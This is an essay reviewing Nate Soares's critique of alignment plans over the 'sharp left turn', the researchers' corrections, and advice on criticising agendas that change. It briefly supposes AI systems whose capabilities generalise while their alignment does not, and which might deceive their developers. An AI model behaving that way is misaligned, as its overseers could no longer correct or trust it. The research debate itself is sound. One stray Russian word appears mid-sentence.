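In July 2022, Soares criticised more than ten plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit he had in mind was the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to start generalising to many new areas at some point, without its alignment generalising too. He compares this to human evolution, in which people evolved to have children but invented birth control once they were clever enough.

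Soares asked whether each plan, if it succeeded, would help with this problem. By his count, at least nine approaches assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. About three approaches that MIRI supported targeted part of it. Natural abstractions might also help, and so might interpretability if researchers were ambitious enough.

Soares was open about how little he knew about some of these plans. Most sections of the post are invented conversations, such as one with an "imaginary, possibly-mischaracterized-by-Nate version" of Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on making AI truthful. He had an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt argue for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. He attributed another proposal to a person whose name he had misplaced. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways,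 and apologised to anyone he had misrepresented.

Soares showed only a few of the dialogues to the people concerned before publishing, because doing so delayed the post. He could not understand Stuart Armstrong's views from Armstrong's public writing, so he sent that section to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to quote them instead of paraphrasing. That section took so long that he decided doing the same for everyone would not be worth the time, and he hoped commenters would correct his mistakes.

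One reader praised Soares for engaging seriously with other people's research, which they thought was rare in the field. Another said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, and argued that a critic who quotes an author can reason carefully about the published words even with a mistaken picture of the author. That is good advice when there is a text, but Soares knew some of the plans, including Evan Hubinger's and Vivek Hebbar's, from conversations and may have had little to quote.

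### What the researchers replied

Several people replied that Soares had misdescribed their plans. Soares had imagined a version of Cotton-Barratt who wants to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Cotton-Barratt answered that this work was never meant to solve the hard bit. He hoped it would leave society better prepared and get talented people working on related problems. He wrote that Soares could blame him for working on something else, but not for missing the point.

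The main author of the truthful AI paper's appendix on alignment supported this by quoting the appendix, which says that its authors "don't mean to suggest that truthfulness will sidestep all difficulties". Soares could have checked that. But the same sentence says that truthfulness, if it worked on more capable systems, "might provide a solution outright", so his reading also had some basis.

Someone who worked on ELK objected that the team explicitly did not plan to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. They wanted reliable answers to a narrow set of questions, just enough to judge whether an action would turn out well. They also saw ELK as one part of choosing the right objective, whereas the sharp left turn is mostly about getting a system to pursue that objective.

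Richard Ngo found that his imaginary counterpart in the dialogue did not see why Soares was worried. Ngo himself was worried, and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, but he didn't see why Soares was so confident. Anyone who knew Ngo only from the dialogue would have thought that he dismissed the problem.

Soares also believed that Wentworth had mostly moved on to describing human values, so he counted natural abstractions as an approach nobody was spending much time on. Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time describing human values, a topic that had just come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He was mainly studying how minds represent abstractions, which was close to the work Soares had praised. The correction mattered because Soares's main complaint was that hardly anyone was working on the hard problem.

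Armstrong came closest to saying that his plan had changed. He explained, in the emails that Soares quoted, that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had "(temporarily?) run their course", and that his company now needed practical experiments. It also had theoretical ideas that it had not yet written up for the public.

Soares concluded from these emails that the company hoped to get image classifiers to ask people for labels when the data were ambiguous. Armstrong commented that asking for labels was a minor part of the company's current methods, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. The company's system was supposed to generate several candidate goals, and asking people was only one possible way to choose among them. He apologised for having "again failed to communicate" what the company was doing. So checking a draft with the proponents and quoting them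 did not prevent a misunderstanding.

Other replies accepted the description but disputed the argument. Rohin Shah agreed that his plans did not deal much with a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the situations he expected.

Christiano answered Soares's objections to ELK directly. Soares had argued that an AI might gain new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, just as people get most of their technical knowledge from culture rather than their genes. Developers who rely on gradient descent to correct bad behaviour might then be unable to correct it in time. Christiano replied that he often thought and wrote about such possibilities, and gave four examples that could threaten his basic plan, including an AI that searches internally for hypotheses. This shows that he had not overlooked the problem, though his plan could still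 fail because of it.

Christiano also disagreed with Soares about how to do research. He wants researchers to find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, work on those, and not become too pessimistic about a direction until they see where it gets stuck. Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely might itself be the hard part. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of a difficulty and saying why it makes particular approaches fail, rather than stating it formally. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it.

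The critic's own position was not entirely clear either. Christiano suspected that he understood MIRI's views better than almost anyone outside it, yet he did not see the sharp left turn as a definite obstacle. Shah had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought it so likely. Soares complained that people kept attributing to him a prediction he had never made, that language models would find ethical questions mysteriously hard.

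### When is "that is not the current version" a fair reply?

When a proponent replies that a criticized claim is out of date, this can mean that the objection no longer applies, or that the critic should have known about the change. The reply is fair in both senses if a later statement was available when the critic wrote, the change bears on the objection, and the proponent says what replaced the old claim.

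A critic who responds to an old statement has done nothing wrong if no later one was available. The proponent should still report any change to the agenda, and the critic should then revise the criticism. A later statement counts as available only if someone who starts from the old text can reasonably find it, for example through a link at the top, so a remark in a talk does not count.

Many changes to an agenda leave an objection to it valid. In the invented "ladder training" agenda, the critic's estimate of about a 40% chance that a flawed model gets through assumed fifty checks. If the current version has only forty, the chance is still about 33%, so mentioning the change does not answer the critic. But suppose the proponents have instead kept all fifty checks and added a second, independent test to each, which catches 95% of the flawed models that get past the first. The chance then falls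 to about 2.5%, and the critic needs a new objection.

A proponent who says an old claim has been dropped, without saying what replaced it, could give the same reply to every criticism, and nobody could test the agenda. "We have dropped that and have nothing in its place yet" is an acceptable answer, because the critic then knows which part of the plan is missing.

Armstrong's reply answers only part of Soares's criticism. Soares had objected that asking for labels is a shallow idea, and Armstrong responded by saying what his company was doing instead and linking to earlier posts about ways to choose among the candidate goals. But Soares mainly wanted to know how anyone could get a highly capable AI to pursue whatever goal its developers had chosen, and a longer list of candidate goals does not help with that.

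If the new version is private, as some of Wentworth's work was in 2023, the reply may be true, but outsiders cannot assess it.

### What a critic can do without a current statement

A critic should first say which version of a theory they are criticizing. If they write only that "shard theory is wrong", proponents can reply that the theory has since changed. Писать about "the theory as Turner and Pope explained it in 2022" avoids this. It also helps to say where an argument was made. In November 2021 Shah drafted a newsletter summary that described something as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase unless he had used it himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He would accept "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo", and Shah thought this was fair.

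The critic can then number the claims and cite a passage for each, or give the date of the conversation it came from. People were still referring to Chan's nine theses more than three years later, partly because each had a number. Claims the critic has inferred need a label, because a critic can easily present their own conclusion as somebody else's plan.

Shah, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, objected to a description of Google DeepMind's plan as having AI systems do "our alignment homework". He imagined a critic replying that nothing else in the company's paper could work for powerful AI, so this was effectively the plan. He would still object, because a sentence that begins "GDM's plan is" is about what Google DeepMind believes, not what the critic believes. The critic could instead write that the company proposes several methods but that only one seems likely to work. Google DeepMind could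 then accept the description of its plan while disputing the critic's judgement of the methods.

Objections last longer if they are conditional. Soares's objection to interpretability is a good example. He thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, the AI's design happened to make it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubted all three, but a reader who disagrees can say which conditions they think will hold. His objection to ELK could take the same form: if an AI gains important abilities outside gradient descent, then gradient descent may not correct the misalignment that comes with them. When a new version of the agenda appears, anyone can check whether it still relies on gradient descent to correct that misalignment.

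Finally, the critic can send a draft with a deadline. Soares would ideally have revised every dialogue until each researcher accepted it, which could have taken months. A critic can instead send each person only the claims attributed to them and ask which they still hold, which they have dropped, and what replaced the dropped ones. If everyone gets the same two weeks, consulting ten people delays the post no longer than consulting one. The critic then publishes on the announced date, names the people who answered, and does not treat silence as agreement.

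It is best for proponents and critics to agree beforehand on what either side may quote. One critic later published their comments on a private draft by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but did not want to put the old draft online just because Altman had shared it.

A proponent might take an hour to mark ten claims as "yes", "no" or "not any more". If the proponent lets the critic publish the answers with a date, other critics can use them too, even if the agenda never gets a fuller statement.
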